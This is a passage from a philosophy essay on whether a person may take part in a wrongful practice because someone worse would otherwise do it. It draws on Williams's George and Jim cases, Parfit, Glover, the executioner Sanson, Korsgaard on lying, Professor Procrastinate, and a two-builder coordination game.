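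George might equally get used to the work and stop slowing it down. Suppose the careful candidate causes 80 units of harm in her first year and the figure rises by 5 each year, while *p* stays at 0.9, so that refusing would lead to 90 units every year. She reduces the harm in the first two years, makes no difference in the third, and increases it from the fourth. After five years the total gain is zero.

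All these figures are guesses, and the person making them often wants the job. George needs the money, and he hears about his keen rival from the man who is trying to place him in the laboratory. Small errors can reverse the conclusion. If *p* is 0.85 rather than 0.9, and the careful candidate would cause 86 units rather than 80, joining is slightly worse than refusing. She should be particularly suspicious of her belief that she is more decent than the usual holder of the post, since he may have believed the same when he applied.

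Glover takes this problem seriously, because most people do not reason very subtly and are inclined to favour themselves. The danger, according to the notes on his essay in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), is that people "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior". At the end of the essay he suggests a remedy, with some irony: when the argument does succeed, it is sometimes better not to publicise the fact. Keeping quiet may protect the public from bad imitations of the argument, but it does not protect the person who is already using it. She would do better to ask someone who dislikes the laboratory, and gains nothing either way, to estimate *p* for her.

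### When everyone makes the same excuse

Suppose George is one of five chemists who could do the job, and each would take it only because he expects that one of the others will if he refuses. Each may be right about the others, yet if all five refused, nobody would do the work.

George's refusal leaves the post empty only if the other four refuse as well. On the figures used earlier, refusing is better than joining if the chance of that is above 20 per cent. If the other four decide independently, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to refuse, because 0.67 to the fourth power is about 0.2, and few people could be that confident about four colleagues.

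But the colleagues may not decide independently, since one refusal can encourage another. Glover calls this effect a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and even fewer people buy it. A profession might turn against weapons work in the same way. Glover concedes that we usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so George can give this possibility some weight but can't count on it.

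Glover doesn't think it helps George to ask, as many people would, what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons's point that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. A fuller description is that George would be taking a job working on chemical weapons that an equally qualified person would take if he refused. Once the description includes this, asking what would happen if everyone did it tends to give the same answer as asking what difference George makes. If the description leaves out what other people will do, the question can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed by a neighbour that had not.

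People in large organisations often add a separate excuse, that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

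This refutes the claim that small harms count for nothing, but it doesn't answer the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway. A bandit who stays at home saves the village a hundred beans only if no other bandit is waiting to take his place.

Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, and this principle seems to cover that case too. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit held that both act wrongly. He said the same of a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Nobody can feel the effect of one press, but the victims end up in agony. Kutz also holds people accountable for harms to which they made no difference,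 but because of their intentions.

The principle applies well to people who work in the laboratory together. It is harder to apply to George and his rival, since only one of them gets the post and the other has done nothing except be willing. In other cases, Parfit thought people should look only at the difference they make. He imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise a lift. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere, where you alone could save ten others. If you go, a fifth person will take your place at the lift. Clearly you should save the ten, even though you would have helped to save a hundred at the lift. Anyone who accepts this but thinks George should refuse the post needs to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to him.

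Parfit later gave up the appeal to joint harm. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He still held that the two gunmen together act wrongly. But if each knew for certain that the other would fire, neither shot by itself made the outcome worse. Whether either man deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe and why he fired. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made it more likely that the other would shoot.

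In the same draft, Parfit says that when aiming for the better outcome has no downside, even the slightest chance that enough others will do the same is enough reason to try. This applies to a chemist whose replacement would be no worse than he is. George's refusal has a downside, because someone keener may take the job, so he needs a fair chance that the others will refuse, not just a slight one.

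He can improve that chance by talking to them. In his earlier book, Parfit argued that someone who has done the best he can alone may still have failed to do what he ought. He should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether he could persuade it to do so. Each of the five chemists could promise to refuse if the other four promise the same. If they trust one another, *p* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, unless the laboratory can find a sixth chemist.

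### The executioner of Paris

Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson as executioner, and Sanson later executed the king. He then served the revolutionary governments that followed, often beheading people he had recently worked for. Applbaum uses Sanson's career to test excuses that lawyers, officials and business executives still make, and writes a defence for Sanson against the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier.

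MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* summarises the debate between Sanson and Mercier. Sanson says that courts decide who dies and that he only carries out their sentences. He argues that if he carried out only the sentences he agreed with, he would be an assassin acting on his own opinions. He also thinks it incoherent to approve of capital punishment but condemn the executioner. Mercier replies that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become a hangman.

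Sanson then claims that without him there would be vigilante justice, which he says is no justice at all. Many vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, he says, but only he could *execute* him. This is the argument that someone worse would do it, but here the someone worse is a mob rather than George's keen rival.

Sanson had some grounds for fearing a mob. In September 1792, crowds in Paris killed more than a thousand prisoners. But shortly before the Revolution, a crowd had freed a man named Jean Louschart as Sanson was about to execute him. According to The Paris Review, public feeling was so strong that the king pardoned Louschart, and France never again broke anyone on the wheel. If Sanson had used a replaceability argument that morning, he would have wrongly concluded that Louschart was going to die whoever held the post.

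The boast about Robespierre also weakens Sanson's case. If only he could turn a killing into a lawful execution, he gave each regime something that an untrained volunteer could not. The governments of the Terror wanted their killings to look lawful, so his refusal might have made that harder. He could answer that they would have hired another trained executioner, but then he can't also claim that he alone protected Paris from the mob.

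In the MIT OpenCourseWare summary, Sanson says he would have resigned if the state had become so unstable that obeying it no longer brought order. Yet he stayed through one upheaval after another. Under every regime he could tell himself that disorder would be worse, so he could always use the argument to justify staying.

### From less harm to permission

If George's estimates are right, the argument shows that less harm will happen if he takes the job. For a consequentialist who has counted all the side effects, that is enough to justify taking it. Glover thinks we should accept the argument when the side effects don't count against taking part, rather than look for an absolute prohibition to defeat it. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that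 other people are likely to suffer so that one person can keep his hands clean.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to killing. In one of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only through an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once. Parfit concludes that X is the real murderer and that Y ought to act, because Y's act is no worse for a man who is about to die anyway.

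People who aren't consequentialists need more than "this leads to less harm" to conclude "I may do this". Williams used the case of George to ask whether the consequentialist answer leaves room for George's integrity. Applbaum holds that anyone who harms others owes each of them a justification she could reasonably accept, and that pointing to good overall results is unlikely to be enough. He leaves open some exceptions, including certain cases in which sticking to a rule would make some people worse off and nobody better off.

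Sanson might have had such a justification for some of the condemned. He could tell a man who was certain to die that an amateur would have botched the execution, so the man had reason to prefer a professional. George has no similar justification to offer people killed by a weapon that the laboratory would not have built without him. He can only tell them that his rival's weapon would have killed a larger number of other people. That may justify what he did, but it relies on the claim that he may harm some people to spare others, and the fact that the laboratory would have replaced him does not support that claim.

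Glover remarks that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or to supervise a gas chamber at Belsen. A reluctant supervisor might well be less cruel than the next applicant, and *p* and the proportion of harm avoided could be the same for his job as for George's. Most people would still reject the excuse from the supervisor, but they might at least consider it from George. Since the figures are the same, people must be responding to what each man would be doing. The supervisor kills people, which a constraint against killing forbids. George does research that others may later use to kill, and he has to decide whether a constraint forbids that, which is a separate question from who else would take the job.

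## What one ought to do when others do not comply

George considers the laboratory job only because of what another chemist will do if he refuses. Much of the case for joining a flawed practice similarly holds that, because others will act wrongly, a person should do something that would make no sense if those others behaved well. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning can go. Some treat other people's wrongdoing as one more fact to plan around. Others think it limits what morality can demand of people who behave well, or relaxes some of the rules that bind them.

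### Wrongdoing as a circumstance

If a child is drowning in a swimming pool and you can save him without serious risk, you ought to jump in. If a lifeguard is on duty, you can probably leave it to her, but if you know that she won't move, you ought to jump in yourself. In *Against Utopianism*, the philosopher David Enoch (2018) uses this case to argue that the lifeguard's failure matters to you only because it leaves the child without help. Whether she is also breaking a duty makes no difference to what you ought to do, so it would be a mistake to try to settle that question first, even if there were time.

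Enoch calls this thesis Merely Circumstances. He thinks that when we decide how to treat someone, we should take the expected behaviour of third parties into account like any other cause. He limits the thesis to third parties because what you may do to an attacker probably depends on whether he is in the wrong. He also accepts that wrongdoing can matter indirectly, for instance if adjusting to it would encourage more of it. A university that treats mothers differently in tenure decisions because they do an unfair share of the housework responds sensibly to an injustice, but may also help make it look acceptable. Enoch doubts that any general rule can settle such conflicts.

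On this view, the prison doctor has the same reason to treat a man the guards have wrongly beaten as she would have if he had fallen down the stairs. If her presence makes the prison look respectable, she should weigh that effect too.

A purist can accept all of this, because Merely Circumstances concerns what the doctor should take as given and does not settle what she may do about it. If a constraint forbids the inspector at the slave port to sign false certificates, it still applies when the governor is wicked and the merchants will not stop. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that consequentialists and deontologists can both deny that noncompliance is special.

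### Doing one's share and no more

Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. Any one adult could rescue all the children, but each ought to rescue one. Nine of them walk away. Most people think the last adult should save all ten children, just as she should if a fallen tree had kept the other nine adults from the water.

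Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, defends an opposing principle. He objects that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on people who comply with it when others don't, which differs from the common complaint that it demands too much. He thinks that helping people in need is a shared task and that each of us is responsible only for our own share, so it is unfair to make me do yours as well if you don't. On his view, nobody has to give up more than they would if everyone did their part.

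Murphy applies this only to beneficence, the duty to help others. Each person individually has the duty not to harm people, so it doesn't shrink to a share of the duty when others fail to comply.

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests the principle with two passers-by, Jane and John, who come across two drowning children. John refuses to help. Jane has saved one child and could save the other with very little sacrifice. According to Horton, Murphy accepts that morality does not require her to save the second child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think Murphy allows exceptions in special emergencies, but not when emergencies keep recurring.

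When John refuses to do his share, either Jane or the second child must bear the consequences. Murphy's principle spares Jane a small burden and leaves the child to drown. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that their suffering is much more serious than the extra burden on the helper. Enoch similarly grants that it may be unfair between Jane and John if she has to do his share, but he replies that Jane also stands in a relation to the child, and the unfairness seems much less important there.

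Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that our shares already depend on what other people do. If one adult at the pond quickly saves all ten children, the other nine no longer have to save one each. If other people's good conduct can reduce my share, it is hard to see why their bad conduct can never increase it.

Horton keeps part of Murphy's idea. Murphy hesitates to call the extra demand unfair in the ordinary sense, because it falls on everyone alike. Horton replies with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work and then insists on a second month. The warden treats a prisoner unfairly even if he does the same to all the others. But unfairness comes in degrees. If the second rescue requires little sacrifice from Jane, her complaint is weak and the child's life easily outweighs it. If doing more than her share would require a great sacrifice, her complaint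 might outweigh the child's life.

On Horton's version, a doctor can reasonably turn down the prison post. She didn't cause the beatings, and it is a lot to ask that she spend years working among the guards to make up for what they and their superiors owe the prisoners. So she may have no duty to join, even if joining would do the most good. This counts against the version of the pragmatic answer on which people *should* take part, but it doesn't help someone who wants to take part and needs to show that he *may*. George, for example, can't justify developing weapons by saying that he has already done his fair share of not developing them.

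### Rules for an ideal world

One might also think that some moral rules suit a world in which people mostly behave well, and that we may relax them when dealing with people who don't. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds room for this idea in Immanuel Kant's work, which is surprising because Kant was famously strict. In a notorious essay, he held that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is inside.

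Korsgaard argues that Kant's principles lead to two different answers about whether one may lie to a murderer. One principle, the Formula of Universal Law, requires us to act only on a rule that we could will everyone to follow. She takes this to mean that an action must still be able to achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances used it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test because nobody would lend if everyone did it. Lying to the murderer passes because he hides his purpose and assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone always lied to murderers.

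The Formula of Humanity is stricter and forbids treating people merely as means. Korsgaard explains that nobody can agree to a deception while being deceived by it, so every liar uses another person's reason as a tool. By this standard the lie to the murderer is wrong too.

She gives the two principles different roles, following Rawls's division between ideal and nonideal theory. In ordinary life we should live up to the Formula of Humanity. In evil circumstances, we may depart from it if living up to it would make us "a tool of evil", and it becomes a goal to work towards. The Formula of Universal Law applies in all circumstances, so nobody may ever do something that others in the same circumstances could not also do.

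Korsgaard prefers this to the common view that we may break a rule when the results of keeping it would be very bad. That view doesn't specify how bad the results have to be, or why slightly bad results aren't enough. Her account also explains why someone might regret a justified lie. He has departed from a standard he identifies with.

The theory depends on her claim that the Formula of Universal Law allows the lie, which *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes. If that formula also forbids all lying, her lower standard is as strict as the higher one in the case she designed it for.

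Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument permits less than someone who wants to join a flawed practice might hope. The murderer wants to exploit your honesty, and the lie stops him. Korsgaard also allows lies as a defence against force, so a priest could tell a raider that a captive is too ill to sail. The inspector is in nearly the opposite position, because the governor wants to exploit his reputation for honesty and he lets the governor do so by signing false certificates.

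His plan also seems to fail the test that Korsgaard never relaxes. He signs false papers to keep a post that lets him free a few people. If every inspector did the same, buyers would learn that the certificates meant nothing, and governors would have no reason to offer anyone the post. So her theory probably doesn't allow him to lie on the slavers' behalf, though it does allow him to lie to them to get people away from them.

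### Planning around one's own failures

A person who joins a flawed practice has to predict her own conduct as well as other people's, but it is less clear that she may take her own conduct as given when deciding what to do.

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, David Estlund (2020) argues that a standard of justice can be true even if there is little or no chance that any society will ever meet it. Enoch agrees that people can't escape a duty by predicting that they will break it. If someone tells you to save a drowning child, you can't excuse yourself by saying "I'm not gonna". But he thinks that one person's likely failure can change what somebody else ought to do. Suppose, in his example, that 110 kilometres per hour would be the best speed limit if everyone obeyed it, but many people drive about 10 per cent too fast. The state might then do better to set the limit at 100, although the drivers'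 habits don't excuse their speeding.

The standard example of planning around one's own failures is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 paper. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes a version in which someone invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he is able to. That is the worst outcome, because nobody will review the book. If he declines, someone else will write a weaker review.

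Possibilists think he ought to accept. They hold that a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her over her life, whether or not she would complete it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019). Actualists think he ought to decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted.

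Each view has an awkward result. If the professor accepts, as possibilists advise, he brings about the worst outcome, however high the stakes. A friend who knew him well would tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. They can also say that the professor has a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write the review.

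Actualists seem to excuse people because of their own vices. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one person now. He could easily kill nobody, but since he would otherwise kill the ten, actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one.

Jackson and Pargetter accept that the professor ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write, although he can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they answer that he can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would be false that he wouldn't write it, so he would have had no duty to say no. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they think the options we should compare depend on the question we are asking. This is consistent, but it doesn't help the professor much when he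 has to answer the invitation.

Many people who join a flawed practice are in his position. Suppose a chemist takes George's job and promises herself that she will resign if the laboratory starts to produce weapons for use. If she keeps her promise, she prevents 10 units of harm. If she breaks it and stays, she adds 30, because by then she is good at the work and has talked herself into it. If she never takes the job, she neither prevents nor adds harm. A possibilist would tell her to join, since she can resign whenever she likes, while an actualist's advice would depend on whether she would actually resign.

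She can't be certain that she will resign, so she has to work with a probability. With these figures, joining reduces harm on average only if that probability is above 75 per cent. At 50 per cent, joining adds an average of 10 units of harm. The money, the friendships and the wish to finish what she has started will all be greater when she reaches the line than when she makes the promise.

Other people should judge the chemist's plan by what she is likely to do. Enoch imagines that the professor has an assistant who answers his invitations. The assistant ought to decline, because she has to take the professor's procrastination as given. Likewise, a friend advising the chemist should consider her record of keeping such promises. The chemist herself may use the prediction as a reason to stay out. But if she joins and fails to resign, she can't defend herself by saying that she was always going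 to stay.

She can also make it more likely that she will resign. A third group of philosophers, the securitists, think a person's expected failures affect her present duties only if she lacks a certain kind of control over them now. So the chemist should look for something she can do today that would settle what she does later. She could tell her family and colleagues exactly what would make her resign, leave a signed letter of resignation with a friend who has permission to send it, and save enough to live on for a year. If these steps raised the chance that she resigns from 50 to 90 per cent, joining would prevent 6 units of harm on average instead of adding 10.

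Strict possibilists have trouble explaining why she should take these steps, since she can resign without them. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about Andy, a selfish man who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads philosophy tonight. Possibilists permit him to play video games instead, because he *could* still give the money. The actualists' question is more useful to someone who knows that she may weaken. If she is unwilling to take any of these steps, she should also lower her estimate of how likely she is to resign.

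People who join a flawed practice because nobody else will stop often expect their rivals to give in to money and ambition, but expect themselves to resist. Unless they have evidence that they are different, they should predict the same behavior from themselves as from their rivals.

### Two builders

The lifeguard decides what to do without considering you, so you can treat her choice as fixed. In many flawed practices, though, the participants are trying to predict one another.

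Take an invented example. Two builders are each deciding whether to build a dangerous machine. Both care only about keeping the risk of disaster low. The risk depends on what they do:

| | Second builder abstains | Second builder builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First builder abstains** | 2% | 20% |
| **First builder builds** | 20% | 18% |

A builder who works alone is careless about some hazards that a second builder would notice, so the risk is slightly lower if both build than if only one does.

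If the first builder is certain that the second will build, he should build too, because this reduces the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. He isn't being greedy, and the second builder can reason in the same way about him. They both build, and the risk is nine times what it would have been if neither had.

It is stable for both to build, because if either stops alone, the risk goes back up to 20 per cent. It is also stable for both to abstain, because if either starts alone, the risk rises from 2 to 20 per cent. They share the aim of keeping the risk low, and the sums are easy. To reach the safer outcome, each needs only enough assurance that the other will abstain.

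They don't need very much. Let *r* be the chance that the other builder goes ahead. If the first builder builds, the risk is 20 − 2*r* per cent on average, and if he abstains, it is 2 + 18*r* per cent. Building is safer only when *r* is above 0.9, because building when the other would have abstained adds 18 percentage points to the risk, while abstaining when the other builds adds only 2. A builder who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will abstain should abstain too, even though he expects the other to build.

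The figures are different once both are already building. Suppose one stops, hoping the other will follow. If the other follows with probability *s*, the risk is 20 − 18*s* per cent, which is less than 18 per cent if *s* is more than one in nine. So stopping first makes sense even when the other will probably carry on, as long as stopping can still restore the original low risk.

### "The others will not stop"

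Suppose each builder initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will build. Both should then abstain, and if both do, the risk is 2 per cent. But before they decide, the first builder announces that the second will never stop and that he must therefore build. In response, the second builder raises her estimate to 95 per cent. At that level building is safer, so she builds, and the first builder sees his prediction confirmed.

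His statement was false when he made it, and it became true because he made it. If she makes the same statement about him, each can point to the other as proof. Either of them would give an outsider an honest and accurate forecast. But he hasn't found out what she would do if she expected him to stop, nor has she found out the same about him.

Enoch mentions this kind of case, in which a duty depends on whether other people do theirs, as a possible exception to his rule that "I'm not gonna" does not excuse anyone from a duty. In one of his examples, two employees agree to complain to the personnel department about an abusive boss, and perhaps each has a duty to go only if the other goes too. If one announces that he is staying at his desk, the other may decide not to go. The first can then say truthfully that there was no point in complaining alone. But he created this excuse himself, and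 it would be odd to let him use it against a colleague who had been ready to go.

This also limits how far the builders can rely on Merely Circumstances, since each can take the other's conduct as given only to the extent that his own conduct doesn't influence it. Enoch distinguishes what *I* ought to do from what *we* ought to do, and thinks the answers can be hard to combine when the "I" is also part of the "we". The answer for the two builders together is plainly that neither should build. If they reply that they will build anyway, they are predicting their own failure, and that prediction excuses them no more than it excuses the man who refuses to save the child.

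Sometimes the forecast does not depend on what he does. The other builder may have finished her machine already, or may want it so much that nothing he says would affect her. He can test this by offering to abstain if she does, on terms that let each inspect the other's workshop. If she turns down a fair offer, he has some evidence that she would build regardless. Without having made one, he has little basis for saying that she won't stop, since he has only seen what she does when she expects him to build.

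As long as both builders care only about the risk, they can mostly believe each other's promises to abstain. A builder who secretly planned to go ahead would gain nothing by making that promise, because he would want the other to build too, which would lower the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. But if being the only one with the machine would bring him money or fame, he has a reason to promise and cheat, and his promise is much less credible without inspection. If he values being the sole builder more than avoiding 18 extra percentage points of risk, he will build even when he is sure that the other will not. Assurance can't prevent this, so someone would have to prohibit or penalise building.

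Assurance is also harder to get when there are more builders. Suppose there are ten, and the risk is 2 per cent if none builds, 20 per cent if exactly one does and 18 per cent if two or more do. The risk is low only if all ten abstain, and even if each is independently 75 per cent likely to, the chance that they all will is only about 6 per cent. Each builder also needs more confidence in the others before abstaining is the safer choice, because each of the other nine must be more than 50 per cent likely to abstain, compared with 10 per cent when there was only one other builder. Ten people who would all prefer to stop could therefore all go ahead, if each thinks that every one of the others will probably build. Private promises between pairs would do little to prevent this. The ten would need an arrangement that reassured them all at once, such as a treaty with inspectors whom they all trust.

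## Refuse or take part: the arguments on both sides

Often there is no treaty and nobody to negotiate one. The practice goes on, and a person who thinks it is wrong has to decide whether to work in it. Some arguments for refusing concern how joining would affect her, and others concern how it would affect the practice.

### Jim and the captives

Bernard Williams paired the case of George the chemist with a harsher one in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied up twenty residents against a wall and are about to shoot them to deter others from protesting against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance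 of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much welfare they produce, thinks Jim should obviously shoot, but Williams objects to the reasoning behind this. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. On this view, Jim is just the person who happens to be able to change the outcome, and what the captain and Pedro want settles what he must do. But people build their lives around commitments, such as a hatred of killing or a campaign against chemical weapons. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to set aside such a commitment whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do, and he calls this demand an attack on the man's integrity.

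Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot and wrong that George should take the job, though purists often cite Jim's case in support of refusing. Williams only hints at his reasons, one of which may be that the captives are actual people standing in front of Jim. Another difference is that the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so nobody ends up worse off. Jim also doesn't have to trust the captain. As Williams later pointed out in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, if the killers in such a case break their word and shoot everyone, the outcome is the same as it would have been after a refusal. Someone who joins a weapons laboratory can't make either claim. Different people may suffer because of her work, and if her hopes fail, she may leave matters worse than if she had stayed away.

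In *Two views on political lesser evil*, Garcia Gibson (2018) argues that refusing can damage integrity too. If Jim believes that every life matters, he fails to act on that belief when he lets nineteen people die. A purist can answer that integrity doesn't depend on how many of one's values an act would serve. George opposes chemical warfare in particular, whereas nearly everyone believes that less harm is better than more.

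This answer explains why the laboratory's offer is worse for George than for a colleague who has never thought about the subject. But it means the colleague has no such reason to refuse, and that a sincere racist would show integrity by refusing to work in a mixed hospital. So integrity can give a particular person a reason to stay out, but the purist needs another argument to show that people in general should.

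It also matters whose lives a refusal puts at risk. Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen, would not accept that the need to survive suspended morality. She thought that accepting this would mean betraying her principles to save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her remarks to suggest that losing one's moral integrity can be part of a person's ruin. But she was risking her own life, while Jim, by refusing, would give up the lives of nineteen other people.

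### Hill on moral purity

The American philosopher Thomas Hill offers reasons that apply to everyone. In *Moral purity and the lesser evil* (1983), he observes that in a morally perfect world nobody would have to choose between doing a lesser evil and letting someone else do a greater one. Hill defends limits on when people should do the lesser evil. Garcia Gibson borrows the words "purism" and "pragmatism" from him, but uses "purism" for a more extreme view, that one may never do any evil to prevent a worse one. Garcia Gibson knows of no author who holds this view, since it would forbid a small lie to save someone from a murderer.

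Garcia Gibson finds four reasons for these limits in Hill's paper. People want to live with others on terms of respect and support, and doing evil to someone goes against that wish even when it prevents something worse. They also want their conduct to express their values. They have an interest in knowing their duties in advance, which is impossible if they must always be ready to do whatever wrong would prevent a greater one. Finally, love and friendship depend on nearly unconditional commitments. Hill contrasts these with the promise of a friend who will never lie to you, beat you or kill you unless doing so would prevent a more serious offence somewhere else. He concludes that one should do a lesser evil only to prevent a *substantially* greater one.

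Garcia Gibson replies that respect and values count on both sides, because a person who prevents the greater evil shows respect for the people it would have hurt. He accepts Hill's points about predictable duties and personal ties, but thinks they do not apply to politicians, who gave up their right to be off call when they took office.

Despite that exception, Hill's argument still applies to most people who are thinking of joining something. A minister may have agreed to be on call, but a doctor reading a job advertisement hasn't. Hill's reasons support the doctor's freedom to refuse, but they don't show that accepting would be wrong, and his conclusion lets her accept if the improvement would be large. On this view, someone who expects to be only slightly better than her replacement should stay out.

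### Legitimation and public refusal

The inspector at the slave port risked making the trade look respectable. Williams calls a related danger the precedent effect. People tend to believe it is permissible for them to do what someone else has actually done, and he thinks this belief influences them whether or not it is valid. The strength of the effect depends on how public the act is and on the person's status. Williams says such considerations mattered a great deal to Thomas More, once Henry VIII's chancellor. Henry wanted More's assent to his break with Rome because people respected More, but More never gave it and was executed in 1535. By contrast, Williams thinks that Jim's situation is too strange for anyone to copy and that George is too obscure to set an example.

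The objection that taking part legitimises a flawed practice is easy to raise, but the effect is hard to measure. Williams complains that philosophers appeal to remote effects so unlikely that nobody would believe in them if they didn't support the respectable answer. His example is the idea that one lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth. A junior clerk who turns down a post because he might legitimise the government is probably making a similar mistake. Someone who takes part could also say that anyone misled by her example is confused, because her reasons for taking part don't apply to them.

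Williams himself accepts that an effect can rest on a confusion and still be real, so legitimation belongs in the calculation. It matters most when the participant improves the practice only slightly. The inspector frees so few captives that even a slight growth in the trade would cancel the good he does. If the captain made Jim's privilege a regular arrangement, however, Jim would save 95 per cent of the captives, and the captain would have to round up more than twenty times as many people before more of them died than would have died without the arrangement.

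Someone who refuses in public can have the opposite effect. Most refusals go unnoticed, and even a famous one may fail to stop anything, as More's failed to stop Henry. But a public refusal can still be worth something when the practice continues. Luis Brandaon reassured a doubtful colleague about the slave trade by telling him that no learned bishop in the African ports had objected. He couldn't have said this if even one of them had objected openly. He still could have if a bishop had only quietly declined to own slaves, so a purist who stays at home and says nothing can't claim this benefit.

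### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Critics often accuse people who refuse of caring more about clean hands than about the victims. Jonathan Glover calls this fault a "possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue, a phrase Williams takes up.

Williams answers that the charge must refer to a particular motive if it is to mean more than "you didn't do what a utilitarian would do". He thinks it applies to someone who cares less about other people than about himself as a person who cares. A man has this fault if he acts out of concern for his image as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. Utilitarians can have it too. Williams describes a man who abandons someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare. If he doesn't seem to care much about the people who benefit, we may suspect that he mainly enjoys seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

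The thought "not through me", which Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, does not by itself express a motive. Anyone who says it must have some other reason for not wanting to do the act. Williams allows that the reason may be mere pride, or a fear of being polluted, which can be cowardly. But it may also be hatred of cruelty, or a refusal to let a man with a gun decide what one does. Williams does not think integrity is a motive at all, so it can't be a suspect one. A person with integrity acts from what he cares about most deeply, and he deliberates about that rather than about his integrity.

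In the earlier book, Williams considers the more specific accusation that Jim would be squeamish to refuse. If Jim's revulsion were only an unpleasant feeling, it would weigh almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim experiences it as a sense that shooting the man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

Williams's defence shows that people can refuse without being self-indulgent, but not that they are right to refuse. He also warns that it is hard to tell which motive is at work, even in oneself. The best evidence is probably what the person does next. A doctor who turns down the prison post and then spends her evenings helping released prisoners lodge complaints evidently cares about them. Williams also gives some weight to whether refusing involves a sacrifice, as it did for the nurse Rebekah Stewart, who gave up the prospect of a pension. The same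 evidence is relevant to people who take part, because someone who likes to think of himself as the realist who does what squeamish people won't may be just as preoccupied with himself.

### What the victims can claim

If Jim refuses, the relatives of the other captives can tell him that he could have prevented their deaths, and Williams agrees that they would be right. The pragmatic case is most persuasive here because people in danger have a claim on anyone who can help them, even if someone else put them in danger.

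The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that another person's wrongdoing could remove this responsibility. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a distant city with a nuclear bomb unless a lawyer, Abrams, tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse and is not responsible for the deaths that follow, because the terrorists' decision comes between his refusal and the explosion. Garcia Gibson replies that a bystander has a duty to push a man out of the path of a murderer's car if he can easily do so, much as Enoch thinks you must save the drowning child if the lifeguard won't.

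Pushing the man aside harms nobody, but people who join a flawed practice may have to harm some victims to help others. The philosopher Terrance McConnell imagines that someone will torture A and B unless you torture C. A and B could complain if you refused, but McConnell thinks C would have a much stronger complaint if you agreed. Garcia Gibson accepts this but thinks a large enough group in place of A and B would have a stronger complaint than C.

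The difficulty doesn't arise in Jim's case because the twenty people who share the risk also stand to gain, and they want him to accept. Few participants are in Jim's position. If the victims say they don't want this kind of help, someone who joins for their sake has to explain why she knows better than they do.

### The duty to choose the lesser evil

Pragmatists also argue from the general principle that a person who can prevent a great evil by producing a lesser one should choose the lesser. Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* attributes this principle to utilitarians, though Nagel thinks their theory leaves out large parts of ethics. Non-utilitarians can accept the principle too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen disavowed utilitarianism but still thought that a person facing two evils should always choose the lesser. Garcia Gibson points out that any objection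 to an act, such as that it is a lie or violates a right, can count towards how evil the act is. Once all such objections are counted, he sees no good reason for a politician to choose the worse option, so he thinks politicians are always permitted, and even required, to do the lesser evil.

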